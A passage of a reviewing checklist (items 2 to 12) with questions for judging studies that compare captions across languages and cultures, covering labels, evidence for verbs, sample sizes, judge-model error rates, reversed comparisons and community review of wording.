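2. Does each cultural label have one clear meaning? "Japanese" might refer to a prompt, a photograph, a writer or a citizen.
3. Do the verbs match the measurements? A description can open with a background or mention one. "Notices", "attends to" and "sees" need evidence about people.
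4. Are there figures for both groups, with the number of photographs and the number of writers or models? Look for the overlap or spread as well as the averages.
5. How often was the judge model wrong in each language, according to people who read that language?
6. Is the result in the past tense, with the model version and the date of the data?
7. Which other explanation do the authors consider most likely, and what did they do to test it? "Culture" is not an explanation until they name something that they or others can measure.
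8. Do important exceptions in the results also appear in the conclusion? Check claims of similarity as carefully as claims of difference.
9. Would the sentence still sound reasonable with the comparison reversed? If "Japanese captions include unnecessary background" seems neutral but "English captions leave out necessary background" seems biased, the authors have made English the standard.
10. Do the tables and figures use parallel labels, honest scales and no flags for languages? Ask how the authors chose their example pictures.
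11. Have people from each group described read the final wording, with time for the authors to change it?
12. What did the authors do differently because of the concerns in their ethics statement?
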